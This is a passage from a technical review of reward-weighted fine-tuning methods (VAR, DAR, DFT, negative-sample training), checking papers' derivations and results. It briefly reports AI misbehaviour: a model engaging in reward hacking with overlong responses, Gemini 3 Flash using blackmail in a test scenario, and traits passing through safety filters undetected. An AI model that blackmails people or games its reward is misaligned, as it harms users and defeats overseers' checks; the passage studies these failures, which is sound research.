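$$-\tfrac12\big[3\log p-\log(1-p)\big],$$

whose slope in $z$ is $-(3-2p)/2$. At even odds the slope is −1, and as $p$ approaches one it approaches −1/2, so it never reaches zero. At $p=0.99$ the loss is about −2.3, at $p=0.999999$ it is about −6.9, and it has no lower limit. The model already gives A almost every time, yet B pulls on the parameters harder than ever.

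In a real model, those parameters also produce the answers to other prompts. Training can keep changing them to make a response less likely even when the model would never give it anyway. Using the advantage itself as the weight causes this problem, because every response below the baseline gets a negative weight. The exponential weight $\exp(\text{advantage}/\beta)$ avoids the problem because it is always positive.

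With non-negative weights, every term $-w\log p$ is zero or positive, so the loss cannot fall below zero. Du and colleagues prove this bound and also state that the loss reaches zero exactly when the model gives all its probability to the response with the largest weight. That is true only if no other response to the prompt has a positive weight. If two responses have weights of 3 and 1, a model that always gave the first would have an infinite loss. The minimum loss is about 1.12, when the model gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%.

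The negative sign is harmful here only when combined with the logarithm and a fixed dataset. DPO passes its log-probabilities through a function that never goes below zero, so its loss has a lower limit even though it pushes rejected responses down. Another option is to minimise the probability of a wrong response instead of its logarithm. In the toy model, the downward pull on an answer with probability $u$ is $1-u$ for the logarithm and $u(1-u)$ for the probability, so when $u$ is 0.01, the pulls are 0.99 and about 0.01.

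On-policy data have the same effect, because a model rarely generates a response that has become improbable. Averaged over the model's own samples, the gradient of the logarithm turns into the gradient of the probability:

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_y\nabla p(y\mid x).$$

The same is true if the sums include only wrong responses. Training on a fixed dataset, by contrast, repeats the rejected response in every epoch, no matter how unlikely it has become.

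As evidence of stability, Du and colleagues plot the average reward on validation prompts while training three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Under DPO the reward fluctuates and tends to decline from early on, while under their weighted loss it rises gradually and levels off. They used the same settings for both methods, so the learning rate may not have been the best one for DPO. The weighted loss also used reward scores, which DPO did not, and the same reward model appears to have scored the results. The curves therefore cannot isolate the effect of the sign of the weights. That would take two runs on the same responses and scores, one with small positive weights on the poor responses and the other with negative weights.

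Even a clean result of that kind would be about optimisation. It would not show that a model at the loss's minimum behaves well on new prompts. The ordinary SFT loss also has a lower limit of zero, and a model can approach it by memorising its training responses, as in the stock-refusal example.

### Training on only correct or only wrong answers

If negative weights were the main cause of overfitting, a model trained on nothing else should do very badly. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tried this on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, generating eight answers per problem from the current model and checking each one automatically. One version of the training raised the probability of correct answers and ignored the wrong ones, much like filtering repeated on fresh samples. Another version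 only lowered the probability of wrong answers. A mixed version used both, but gave correct answers a tenth of the weight. The results, in per cent, are for one attempt (pass@1) and for 256 attempts (pass@256):

| Test | Attempts | Before training | Correct only | Wrong only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| MATH | 256 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
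| AIME 2025 | 256 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC23 | 1 | 41.0 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 62.0 |
| AMC23 | 256 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

Training only on correct answers and training only on wrong answers improved first-attempt accuracy by similar amounts. Given many attempts, however, the model trained only on correct answers solved fewer problems than it had before training. On MATH, this was already true by the fourth attempt. Its entropy on test problems dropped quickly, while the model trained only on wrong answers kept its entropy close to the original level. The MATH result is more reliable than the AIME result, because AIME has only 30 problems and the ten-point difference between the two models comes from three of them.

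A second model, Qwen3-4B, has a mode for reasoning at length before it answers, but the team trained it with that mode off. Training on correct answers alone brought no improvement. Training on wrong answers alone raised its first-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieves with the reasoning mode on.

Zhu and colleagues say that the version trained only on correct answers tends to overfit to them, because it solved more of its training problems on all eight attempts than any other version did. High training accuracy alone does not show overfitting, but on MATH this model did better than the wrong-only version on the training problems and worse on the test problems, so its generalisation gap was wider. On first attempts at the other two tests, it did slightly better than the wrong-only version. The evidence that training only on correct answers reduces variety is therefore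 stronger than the evidence that it harms accuracy on new problems.

### Where the probability goes

The difference comes from how a model turns scores into probabilities. Each possible token or answer has a score, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. A gradient step that makes one answer more likely raises its logit and lowers all the others, each in proportion to its current probability. A step that makes an answer less likely does the reverse.

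Suppose a problem has two correct answers, A and B, such as two valid solutions, and two wrong ones, C and D. One step of size 1 on the log-probability has these effects:

| Answer | Before | After raising A | After lowering C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| B (correct) | 30% | 18% | 34% |
| C (wrong) | 20% | 14% | 7% |
| D (wrong) | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Raising the probability of A lowers that of B, an equally good answer. Lowering C raises both correct answers, giving them a combined probability of 83%, compared with 79% when A is raised. Reward-weighted SFT with several responses per prompt can restore B's probability when it trains on B, but if A is the only response to the prompt, B is not in the training data.

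When training lowers the probability of a wrong answer, though, the answers that were already most likely gain the most, so D loses a little in the last column. If D had been the only correct answer, lowering C would have made the model slightly less likely to answer correctly. The method relies on the model's existing preferences being sound, and Zhu and colleagues say that it refines what the model knows and does not teach new behaviour.

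In on-policy training, updates become rarer as the model gives fewer wrong answers, and a problem produces no more updates once its wrong answers stop. If C came from a fixed dataset with a constant negative weight, the updates would continue even after C's probability had fallen almost to zero. Each update would raise A's logit by more than B's, and in this toy model nearly all the probability would end up on A. Negative weights can therefore preserve variety in on-policy training but destroy it when the data and weights are fixed.

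Zhu and colleagues found that even with on-policy training, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps when the model trained on wrong answers alone. With the mixed version, it did not. The quality of the wrong answers may matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near-misses than from random errors, and proposes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

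### From mathematics to alignment data

Probabilities sum to one for any kind of text, so training a model to imitate one good reply to a request for advice also lowers the probability of other good replies. Lowering the probability of poor replies, however, may not work as well for advice as it did in mathematics.

A wrong answer to a maths problem is wrong whatever the other answers are, but a reward model gives only relative scores, and training often subtracts the batch average from them. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the sign of a reply's weight can then depend on what else is in the batch. A reply scoring 8 gets a negative weight alongside replies scoring 9 and 10, but a positive weight alongside replies scoring 6 and 7. In a preference dataset, the rejected reply may be perfectly acceptable, and pushing the model away from it also discourages whatever was good about it. Zhu and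 colleagues leave open how their methods would perform with graded rewards or on subjective tasks.

The usefulness of a high pass@256 score also depends on recognising the correct answer among 256 attempts. A program can sometimes do that in mathematics, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually sees a single reply. Variety still matters for chatbots, for example when many users ask similar questions, but pass@k does not measure that benefit.

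The experiments also used mainly Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so training could shift probability towards correct answers it already produced. But alignment training sometimes has to introduce behaviour that the model hardly ever shows. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request in 50 equally likely harmful ways and almost never refuses. Lowering the probability of one of those responses mostly makes the other 49 more likely. A developer who wants the model to refuse needs at least some refusals with positive weights.

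## Experiments with reward weights on alignment data

In experiments on conversations that test helpfulness and safety, reward-weighted SFT usually scores higher than DPO and online reinforcement learning. But researchers mostly report final scores, which cannot show whether the weights reduce overfitting. Google DeepMind has studied filtering and found that it often fails to remove unwanted behaviour.

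### Advantage-Leftover-Lunch

Advantage-Leftover-Lunch (A-LoL), which Baheti and colleagues published in 2024, already came close to reward-weighted SFT. It trains on responses collected in advance and treats each whole response as a single action. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT*, an early version of *RLHF in an SFT Way*, write the gradient of its loss as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[A(x,y)\,\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\right],$$

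where $A$ is the advantage. The ratio is 1 at the start of training, so the first step is the same as in SFT weighted by the advantage. Later, the ratio gives more weight to responses that have become more probable. A-LoL clips it to a narrow range around 1 to keep training stable.

Du and colleagues object that clipping hides small differences in reward, but their example shows an effect of weighting by raw reward, not of clipping. In the example, two responses with rewards of 100 and 99 end up with almost equal probabilities, since 100/199 is about one half, whereas exponential weights with a temperature of 1 would split them 73 to 27. A-LoL weights by the advantage instead, so with a baseline of 98 the two weights would be 2 and 1.

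Their other objection is that the advantage can be negative, which leaves the loss with no lower bound. Clipping does matter here. Without it, the ratio would shrink along with the probability of a rejected response, and training would lower that probability less and less. In the form that Du and colleagues analyse, clipping keeps the ratio above a minimum, so training continues to push the probability down.

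### How Du and colleagues tested their method

In Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), Du and colleagues use an exponential weight instead of the advantage. They estimate the normalising constant $Z(x)$ by using a reward model to score every response in a batch of eight as an answer to every prompt in the batch, which gives 64 scores. They compute these scores before training and store them on disk.

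The experiments tested the method on HHA, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two model responses. Its 8,200 test conversations fall into four subsets. One contains attempts to elicit harmful responses, and the other three contain requests for advice or help.

The experiments used OffsetBias for training, a set of 8,500 samples designed to correct biases in reward models, such as a preference for long answers. HHA's own training set was unsuitable because the reward model often scored the rejected responses there above the chosen ones, so reward weights would have favoured responses that people had turned down. The reward model had itself been trained on OffsetBias, so its scores agreed with the data better than they often would in practice. One advantage of OffsetBias for testing is that the HHA prompts come from a different collection than the training prompts.

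The reward model also produced the main test scores, so its errors can affect both the weights and the results.

### Gains over DPO

Du and colleagues trained four Llama models and six Qwen2.5 models, starting from either the pretrained model or one already trained with SFT. The scores below are average rewards over the four HHA subsets.

| Model | Untrained | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
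|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 25.9 | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3B | 30.3 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 8B | 37.7 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama 13B | 29.6 | 51.6 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 29.1 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 30.4 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 59.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.0 | 63.2 | 67.2 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 44.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
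| Qwen 14B | 36.6 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 37.3 | 34.0 | 48.7 | 30.6 | 52.5 |

VAR scores higher than DPO in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Du and colleagues report an average gain of 7.16% in the journal version's abstract. The 20 differences average 6.4 points, or 5.0 points without the 32-billion-parameter model, which they trained at reduced numerical precision to save memory. DPO made that model worse than it was before training. On three of the Qwen models, DPO also did worse after SFT than without it. As with the training curves, DPO may have been poorly tuned.

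For the Llama models, VAR's average lead over DPO shrinks from 6.6 to 1.9 points when both methods start from a model that has already had SFT. We would expect this if VAR's advantage came mainly from including SFT, which DPO alone doesn't provide. The lead does not shrink for the Qwen models, although DPO's poor results after SFT make those comparisons hard to interpret.

Response length, however, may cause the reward scores to understate VAR's lead over DPO. The reward model still favours long responses, and after SFT, DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced responses about twice as long as VAR did. When a user asked how to find out how much fuel a car holds, the SFT model's short, correct answer scored 31.4, and the answer after SFT and VAR scored 31.7. DPO's answer after SFT digressed into limits on storing gas in vehicles and scored 60.8. DPO without SFT produced a list that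 repeated the same steps and scored 52.3.

Du and colleagues also ran a more independent check, in which GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the dataset's chosen responses on 99 conversations sampled from each subset. VAR won more often than DPO for most models, about as often for the 13-billion-parameter Llama, and slightly less often for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. They also trained three Llama models that had already been through RLHF. On the helpfulness subsets, VAR's win rates were 64%, 77% and 78%, against 32%, 63% and 52% for DPO. They say that VAR did better on every subset, but on conversations about harmful requests, the 3-billion-parameter model won 76% with DPO and 63% with VAR.

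### Speed and general ability

Du and colleagues also compared VAR with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that generates several responses to each prompt and uses the group's scores as a baseline. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO scored slightly higher (68.2 against 67.3) but took 174 minutes per epoch, compared with 42 for VAR. On the Llama model of the same size, VAR scored 61.5 in 37 minutes, and GRPO scored 60.3 in 188 minutes after an initial round of SFT. VAR was therefore about 4.1 times as fast on Qwen and 5.1 times as fast on Llama, so only the Llama result matches the abstract's claim of more than five times. These times are for one epoch, not for reaching a given score, and they appear to leave out the time for computing the rewards in advance. GRPO's score on the Llama model is also low compared with DPO's, which reached 69.0 after SFT.

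The test of general abilities used two 7-billion-parameter models, trained on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, scored by GPT-4. VAR and A-LoL trained on the best response to each prompt, and DPO trained on the best and worst. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average over four benchmarks was 61.8 before training, 57.4 after DPO, 62.4 after A-LoL and 68.4 after VAR. VAR raised the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 29.3 to 61.4, but lowered it on school mathematics from 86.1 to 74.3. DPO lowered the mathematics score by about as much, and the coding score from 64.6 to 33.5. On two tests of open-ended conversation, DPO did slightly better on one and VAR on the other.

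Choosing the best of four responses had already filtered the data and left one response per prompt, so the reward weights in this experiment could only change how much each prompt counted.

### Does the reward cancel out of the weight?

The batch estimate of $Z(x)$ raises the more basic problem mentioned earlier, that an example's reward may nearly cancel out of its own weight. To see how completely it cancels, take VAR's weight for the $i$-th example in the batch:

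$$w_i=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)\,\exp\!\big(r(x_i,y_i)/\beta\big)}{\sum_j p_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)\,\exp\!\big(r(x_i,y_j)/\beta\big)}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\!\Big(-g_{ij}+\frac{r(x_i,y_j)-r(x_i,y_i)}{\beta}\Big)},\qquad g_{ij}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)}.$$

Du and colleagues do not make the following calculation. Suppose one prompt in the batch is the question about the fuel tank, and the other seven responses are about baking, tax forms and so on. Suppose the reference model assigns the real answer, which is 100 tokens long, a log-probability of −100. It assigns each unrelated text of the same length −150, since the opening words are unlikely after that prompt but the rest is fluent English. Then $g_{ij}$ is 50. If all the rewards are equal, the sum in the denominator is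 $7e^{-50}$, or about $10^{-21}$, so the weight is almost exactly 1. The weight would fall to one half only if the reward for each unrelated text exceeded the reward for the real answer by about $48\beta$.

The table shows how the weight changes with reward at $\beta=1$ for the printed formula and two variations. The first variation averages log-probabilities over tokens, so they differ by 0.5 instead of 50 between the two kinds of text. The second adds an equally probable response to the same prompt to the batch.

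| Own reward minus the others' | Printed formula | Averaged over tokens | Second response to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The printed formula gives every example almost the same weight, which makes VAR almost the same as ordinary SFT. Averaging over tokens would restore the influence of the reward, but the printed algorithm uses the probability of the whole response. The code would show whether the experiments also used the whole-response probability.

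Paired responses are unlikely to help. UltraFeedback supplied one response per prompt. OffsetBias contains pairs, but Du and colleagues shuffle the data before dividing it into batches of eight. Even if both responses in each pair were training examples, fewer than one response in a thousand would share a batch with its partner. If a pair did share a batch, length could outweigh reward. For example, if one response is 40 tokens longer and each extra token has a log-probability of −1, the shorter response gets almost all the weight unless its reward is about $40\beta$ lower.

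The appendix does not resolve the problem either. Its example with rewards of 100 and 99 assumes two responses to the same prompt that share an exact $Z(x)$. Du and colleagues report that the variance of their estimate falls sharply as the batch grows from two to eight. The printed estimate is a sum, and adding independent terms to a sum cannot reduce its variance, so they probably plotted an average. But averaging only multiplies all the weights by the batch size, and the reward still cancels.

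Several results fit the idea that VAR behaves much like SFT. Its responses are about as long as the SFT model's, and changing the batch size barely affects the benchmark average, which was 67.5, 68.3 and 68.4 for batches of two, four and eight examples. But VAR could also produce these results if its reward weights were working. A comparison with ordinary SFT on the same responses would settle the question. Du and colleagues report how long SFT takes (28 minutes per epoch, against 37 for VAR), but their score tables don't include it.

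The reward should not cancel in the version that estimates $Z(x)$ from the reference model's own responses. That version had almost the same benchmark average as the batch version. If the reward did cancel in the batch version, comparing the two effectively compares real reward weights with plain SFT, and the weights barely changed the average. They shifted individual scores by up to three points, improving mathematics and reasoning but lowering coding and general knowledge.

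Du and colleagues do not measure overfitting in any of their experiments. They do not report rewards on the training prompts, vary the number of epochs to look for memorisation, or count distinct answers to the same prompt. The nearest evidence is their validation reward curve for DPO, which declines. The decline could come from overfitting or from unstable training steps that hurt performance on training and validation prompts alike, and telling these apart would require matching curves for the training prompts.

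### Weighted SFT on the model's own responses

He et al. avoid estimating $Z(x)$. Their method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), weights the current model's own responses by $(p_0/p_t)^{\alpha}\exp(A/\beta)$, as described earlier. To calculate the advantage $A$, DAR subtracts the average reward of several responses to the same prompt from each response's reward, then rescales the advantages in the batch to a standard deviation of 1.

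The team trained Qwen2-7B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, with a larger Qwen model as the source of rewards. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the results with the starting model's responses on 1,000 test prompts. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Summaries | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 67.2 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
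| DPO on new responses | 78.5 | 88.9 | 83.6 |
| GRPO | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 93.2 | 85.8 |

DAR's average of 92.4% is seven points above GRPO's, mostly because of its lead on summaries. The two are level on harmlessness, within the margin of error. When the team repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and a newer judge, GPT-5.1, DAR led GRPO by 12 points on summaries, 9 on helpfulness and less than 2 on harmlessness. Training DPO on newly generated responses raised its average by about 8 points, nearly as much as the 9-point gap between online DPO and DAR. A comparison between reward-weighted SFT on fresh responses and DPO on old ones would therefore attribute to the weights much of the improvement that came from the fresh responses.

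Part of DAR's gain also comes from its two KL terms, one tied to the original model and the other to the current one. He et al. added both terms to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't use weighted SFT. On the helpfulness task, this raised PPO's win rate over the starting model from 81% to 88%, or to 90% with PPO's usual clipping.

He and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on stability than the VAR experiments do. They optimised the same objective with both ordinary reinforcement learning and weighted SFT. The reward collapsed during the reinforcement learning runs but stayed steady under weighted SFT, and PPO with both KL terms varied much more across random seeds. These results support the claim that weighting stabilises optimisation, but they do not address the generalisation gap.

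Positive weights did not prevent over-optimisation. When He and colleagues removed the tie to the original model by setting $\alpha=0$, the trained model began to write needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never reached an end-of-text marker. They call this reward hacking. The loss was still a sum of positively weighted SFT terms, so the factor based on the original model's probabilities had prevented over-optimisation before.

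They also claim that DAR reaches a higher reward for the same amount of drift. But they measure DAR's drift as a weighted average of its divergences from the original model and from the current one, while they measure the other methods' drift only from the original model. If a model is 50 nats from the original and 1 nat from the current version, the average at $\alpha=0.1$ is $0.1\times50+0.9\times1=5.9$ nats. The plots therefore cannot show which method stays closer to the original model.

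DAR's weights are less finely graded than its formula suggests. In the ablations, the temperature $\beta$ was often 0.05, and weights were capped at 20, the limit that worked best. With these settings, a response needs to score only 0.15 standard deviations above average to reach the cap, because $\exp(0.15/0.05)$ is about 20, while a response 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05. If rewards follow a normal distribution, about 44% of responses get the maximum weight and another 44% get 0.05 or less, so the method nearly amounts to keeping the better half. The factor based on the original model changes the score needed to reach the cap. If the current model gives a response $e^{30}$ times its original probability, the factor at $\alpha=0.1$ is $e^{-3}$, and the response has to score 0.30 standard deviations above average.

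He et al. compared DAR with filtering, starting from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and using a reward model trained on human preferences. The filtering baseline generated several responses per prompt, trained on the best one and repeated the process. After a correction for length, it won 49.8% of comparisons with the starting model, which is no improvement, while DAR won 54.2%. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation graded from 1 to 10, the starting model scored 8.33, filtering 8.38 and DAR 8.54. DAR also trained on many more of the generated responses and was kept close to the original model, so the experiment doesn't show that graded weights caused its better results. It suggests that keeping only the best response is a poor way to use the scores.

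### Filtering out unsafe behaviour

A safety filter removes training responses that show an unwanted trait, and is easier to build than a graded reward. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (Engels and Nanda, June 2026) examines why these filters work so poorly. An earlier post in the same series, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, traced many of Gemini's safety-related traits to pretraining and SFT, which made the SFT data a natural place to intervene.

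The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It expressed negative emotions when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. When asked to summarise documents from 2026, it doubted that the year was 2026. It also used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. To find where these traits came from, the team took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, another language model, and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on those prompts, paired with responses from different models.

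The blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with those from Olmo's own data, which two other models had written. Negative emotion fell whichever model had written the responses, so it probably depends on something in Gemini's own SFT prompts.

The team then looked at the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the doubts about the date, and swapping the two removed them. But when the team dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the others, the doubts remained almost as strong. The same pattern held for blackmail, with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

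Reward weights have the same limitation as the filter. Setting a weight to zero removes a response from the target without replacing it, so the loss no longer depends on how the model answers that prompt. The model's behaviour there comes from pretraining and from what it learned from the other 9,266 prompts. Replacing the response gives the model a different answer to learn. Reward weights could have a similar effect if the data contained both Gemini's and Olmo's responses to each prompt and the reward favoured Olmo's, but the team did not test this.

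Google DeepMind's post lists seven possible reasons why filtering failed. One is that mild examples of the trait escape the filter and the model generalises from them. Another is that the remaining data still fit an assistant with a particular character, and the model takes on the rest of that character's traits. The experiments could not distinguish between these two explanations, but they did show that a small amount of data may be enough to produce a trait. The rate of blackmail rose when the team used Gemini's responses for 89 prompts from a safety dataset, under 1% of the total, and Olmo's for the rest.

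The filters in these experiments selected prompts by topic and did not score each response for the unwanted trait. A better detector might catch more of the mild examples, but detection can fail completely. In Anthropic's work on subliminal learning, a student model picked up a teacher's traits from data that had been filtered to remove any sign of them. Neither prompted language models nor the researchers who read many of the examples could reliably detect the traits. A reward model that scores the text would have no basis for giving those responses lower weights. This kind of transfer failed when the teacher and student had different base models. Engels and Nanda therefore doubt that it explains their own results, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters.

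Which model writes the responses can also affect general ability. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to show concern for animal welfare. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial responses, and then either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen model rewrote them to make the reasoning more explicit. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced more concern for animals but also a larger drop in the model's score on graduate-level science questions. A reward model that scored responses for concern about animals would probably favour GPT-4.1's rewrites. Reward weights based on those scores would then strengthen the intended behaviour but also increase the loss of general ability, which the scores do not measure.

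## Weights taken from the model's own probabilities

The most explicit claims that weighting reduces overfitting come from methods that need no reward. These methods compute each training example's weight from the probability the model assigns to it. The weight therefore doesn't measure the example's quality, and a right answer and a wrong answer with the same probability get the same weight.

Probability weights also change as the model learns, so a method can stop training on a token once the model has learned it.

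### How Dynamic Fine-Tuning works

Wu and colleagues derive Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) by writing SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning averages $r\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)$ over responses that the model generates. SFT generates nothing, but its gradient for a training response $y^*$ has the same form:

$$\nabla\log p(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{p(y\mid x)}\cdot\nabla\log p(y\mid x).$$

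The indicator $\mathbf 1[y=y^*]$ is 1 for the training response and 0 for all others. On this reading, SFT rewards only an exact match, and the reward is 1 divided by the response's probability. The reward is 2 for a response with probability 0.5 and 100 for one with probability 0.01. Wu and colleagues blame this implicit reward for unstable training and for overfitting to rare responses. They multiply the loss by the response's probability, which cancels the division and makes the reward 1 for every training response.

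The probability of a whole response is usually too small to serve as a weight. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the response has a probability of about $7\times10^{-10}$. DFT therefore weights each token by its own probability $p_t$:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t\Big].$$

The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that the program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. The result is the same as maximising the sum of the token probabilities, whereas SFT maximises the sum of their logarithms.

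The gradient of the loss with respect to the target token's logit has magnitude $1-p$ under SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. For probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, the magnitudes are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01 under SFT, and about 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01 under DFT. DFT therefore almost eliminates the gradient on the least likely tokens, where SFT's gradient is largest.

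These numbers also weaken part of the argument for DFT. An implicit reward of 100 does not make the gradient explode, because the formula multiplies it by the model's 0.01 chance of generating the response, and the two cancel. The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the target's logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

A better argument for DFT is that improbable tokens are often noise. Wu and colleagues compare DFT to a method for learning from unreliable demonstrations, which gives less weight to actions that an earlier model predicted poorly. But a token can also be improbable because the model has yet to learn something, so DFT is slow when alignment training has to introduce a new behaviour. Suppose a model complies with harmful requests, and the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.001. In the toy model with one parameter, raising that to 0.5 takes about 130 times as many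 steps under DFT as under SFT. Going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes about the same number of steps under both.

### Results in maths and code

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked maths solutions and tested them on five sets of problems. They also ran the importance-weighted SFT of Qin and Springenberg, which weights a response by how much more probable it has become since training began. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

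| Model | Before | SFT | Importance-weighted SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 39.6 | 37.2 |

DFT beat SFT on every model, and on the smaller Qwen model its gain was more than seven times SFT's. Poor tuning of SFT probably doesn't explain this, because DFT did better at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried on that model.

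The quality of the data may explain more. SFT lowered the Qwen models' scores on some tests. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 6.7% to 2.5% after SFT but rose to 8.6% after DFT. If the training solutions are worse than what the model can already write, a method that learns less from them has an advantage. On a better dataset, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, DFT's lead over SFT on the smaller Qwen model shrank from 13.6 points to 9.0.

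Wu and colleagues also combined DFT with an outside score. The smaller Qwen model answered each of 100,000 questions four times, and an automatic check kept about 140,000 correct answers. SFT on these answers scored 24.0%, and adding DFT's probability weights raised the score to 35.4%. GRPO, the online reinforcement learning method, scored 32.0%.

For programming, Wu and colleagues trained on the best-rated response to each of 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model built for coding solved 62.2% of the HumanEval problems before training, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT. Zhu and colleagues, who proposed Anchored SFT, got the opposite result with Llama 2 7B, which is much weaker at programming. Its average over four coding tests rose from 20.3% to 26.4% with SFT but fell to 19.8% with DFT. Weighting by the model's own probabilities works better when the model is already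 good at the task. Wu and colleagues themselves say that ordinary SFT may remain the better choice for teaching facts.

### What the token probabilities show

The claim of "reduced overfitting" is based on a plot of the probabilities that the trained models assign to tokens in their training data. SFT raised probabilities generally, mostly those of the least likely tokens. DFT raised some tokens' probabilities towards one and lowered others towards zero. Many of the tokens with the lowest probabilities were commas and words such as "the" and "let". Models trained with DPO, PPO and GRPO showed a milder form of the same pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that training should not aim to fit every token equally well, and they interpret the larger share of poorly fitted tokens as a sign of better regularisation.

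The plot covers only training data, so it does not measure a generalisation gap. It is also what we would expect from a model that has lost variety. Suppose that after a certain phrase, 75% of the training examples continue with A and 25% with B. SFT does best by giving A a probability of 75%. DFT maximises

$$0.75\,p+0.25\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of A. This rises all the way to $p=1$. A model trained to that point gives every A in the data a probability of one and every B a probability of zero, which would produce two groups on the plot. The many B tokens that the model no longer fits are then evidence of collapse onto the commonest wording.

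*InfoSFT* reports evidence of this collapse. When its team trained two Qwen models and a Llama model with DFT, the entropy of the Qwen models' answers fell towards zero, while SFT kept it high. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, SFT did better than DFT in five of six comparisons across three models and two maths tests. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500, which scored 53.4% after SFT but 65.4% after DFT.

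Wu and colleagues had instead sampled each answer at random from the model's probabilities, which puts a model with spread-out probabilities at a disadvantage. Suppose a solution has 40 critical tokens, and one model gives each correct token a probability of 95% while another gives it 99.9%. Both models get every token right under greedy decoding, but under random sampling the first gets all 40 right only 13% of the time, compared with 96% for the second. Some of DFT's lead in the table probably comes from having sharper probabilities, although the two teams also used different learning rates for some models.

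### DFT's drift and the KL anchor

Zhu and colleagues analyse DFT within reward-weighted regression, the framework that goes back to Peters and Schaal. In the tighter lower bound on expected reward that Qin and Springenberg derived, the auxiliary distribution is free. DFT on whole responses amounts to making it proportional to the data distribution times the model's current probability. Let $X$ be the probability that the model gives to a training response. Zhu and colleagues show that DFT's bound exceeds SFT's by an amount proportional to

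$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,\log X)}{\mathbb{E}[X]},$$

which is positive unless all the training responses are equally probable. They use this to explain why DFT scores higher.

The proof, however, drops constants that differ between the two bounds. SFT's full bound is exact when the model equals the reference model, so no other bound can be tighter at that point. For example, if both models give two rewarded responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected reward and SFT's full bound are both 1, while DFT's full bound is about 0.93. The theorem therefore cannot explain DFT's results.

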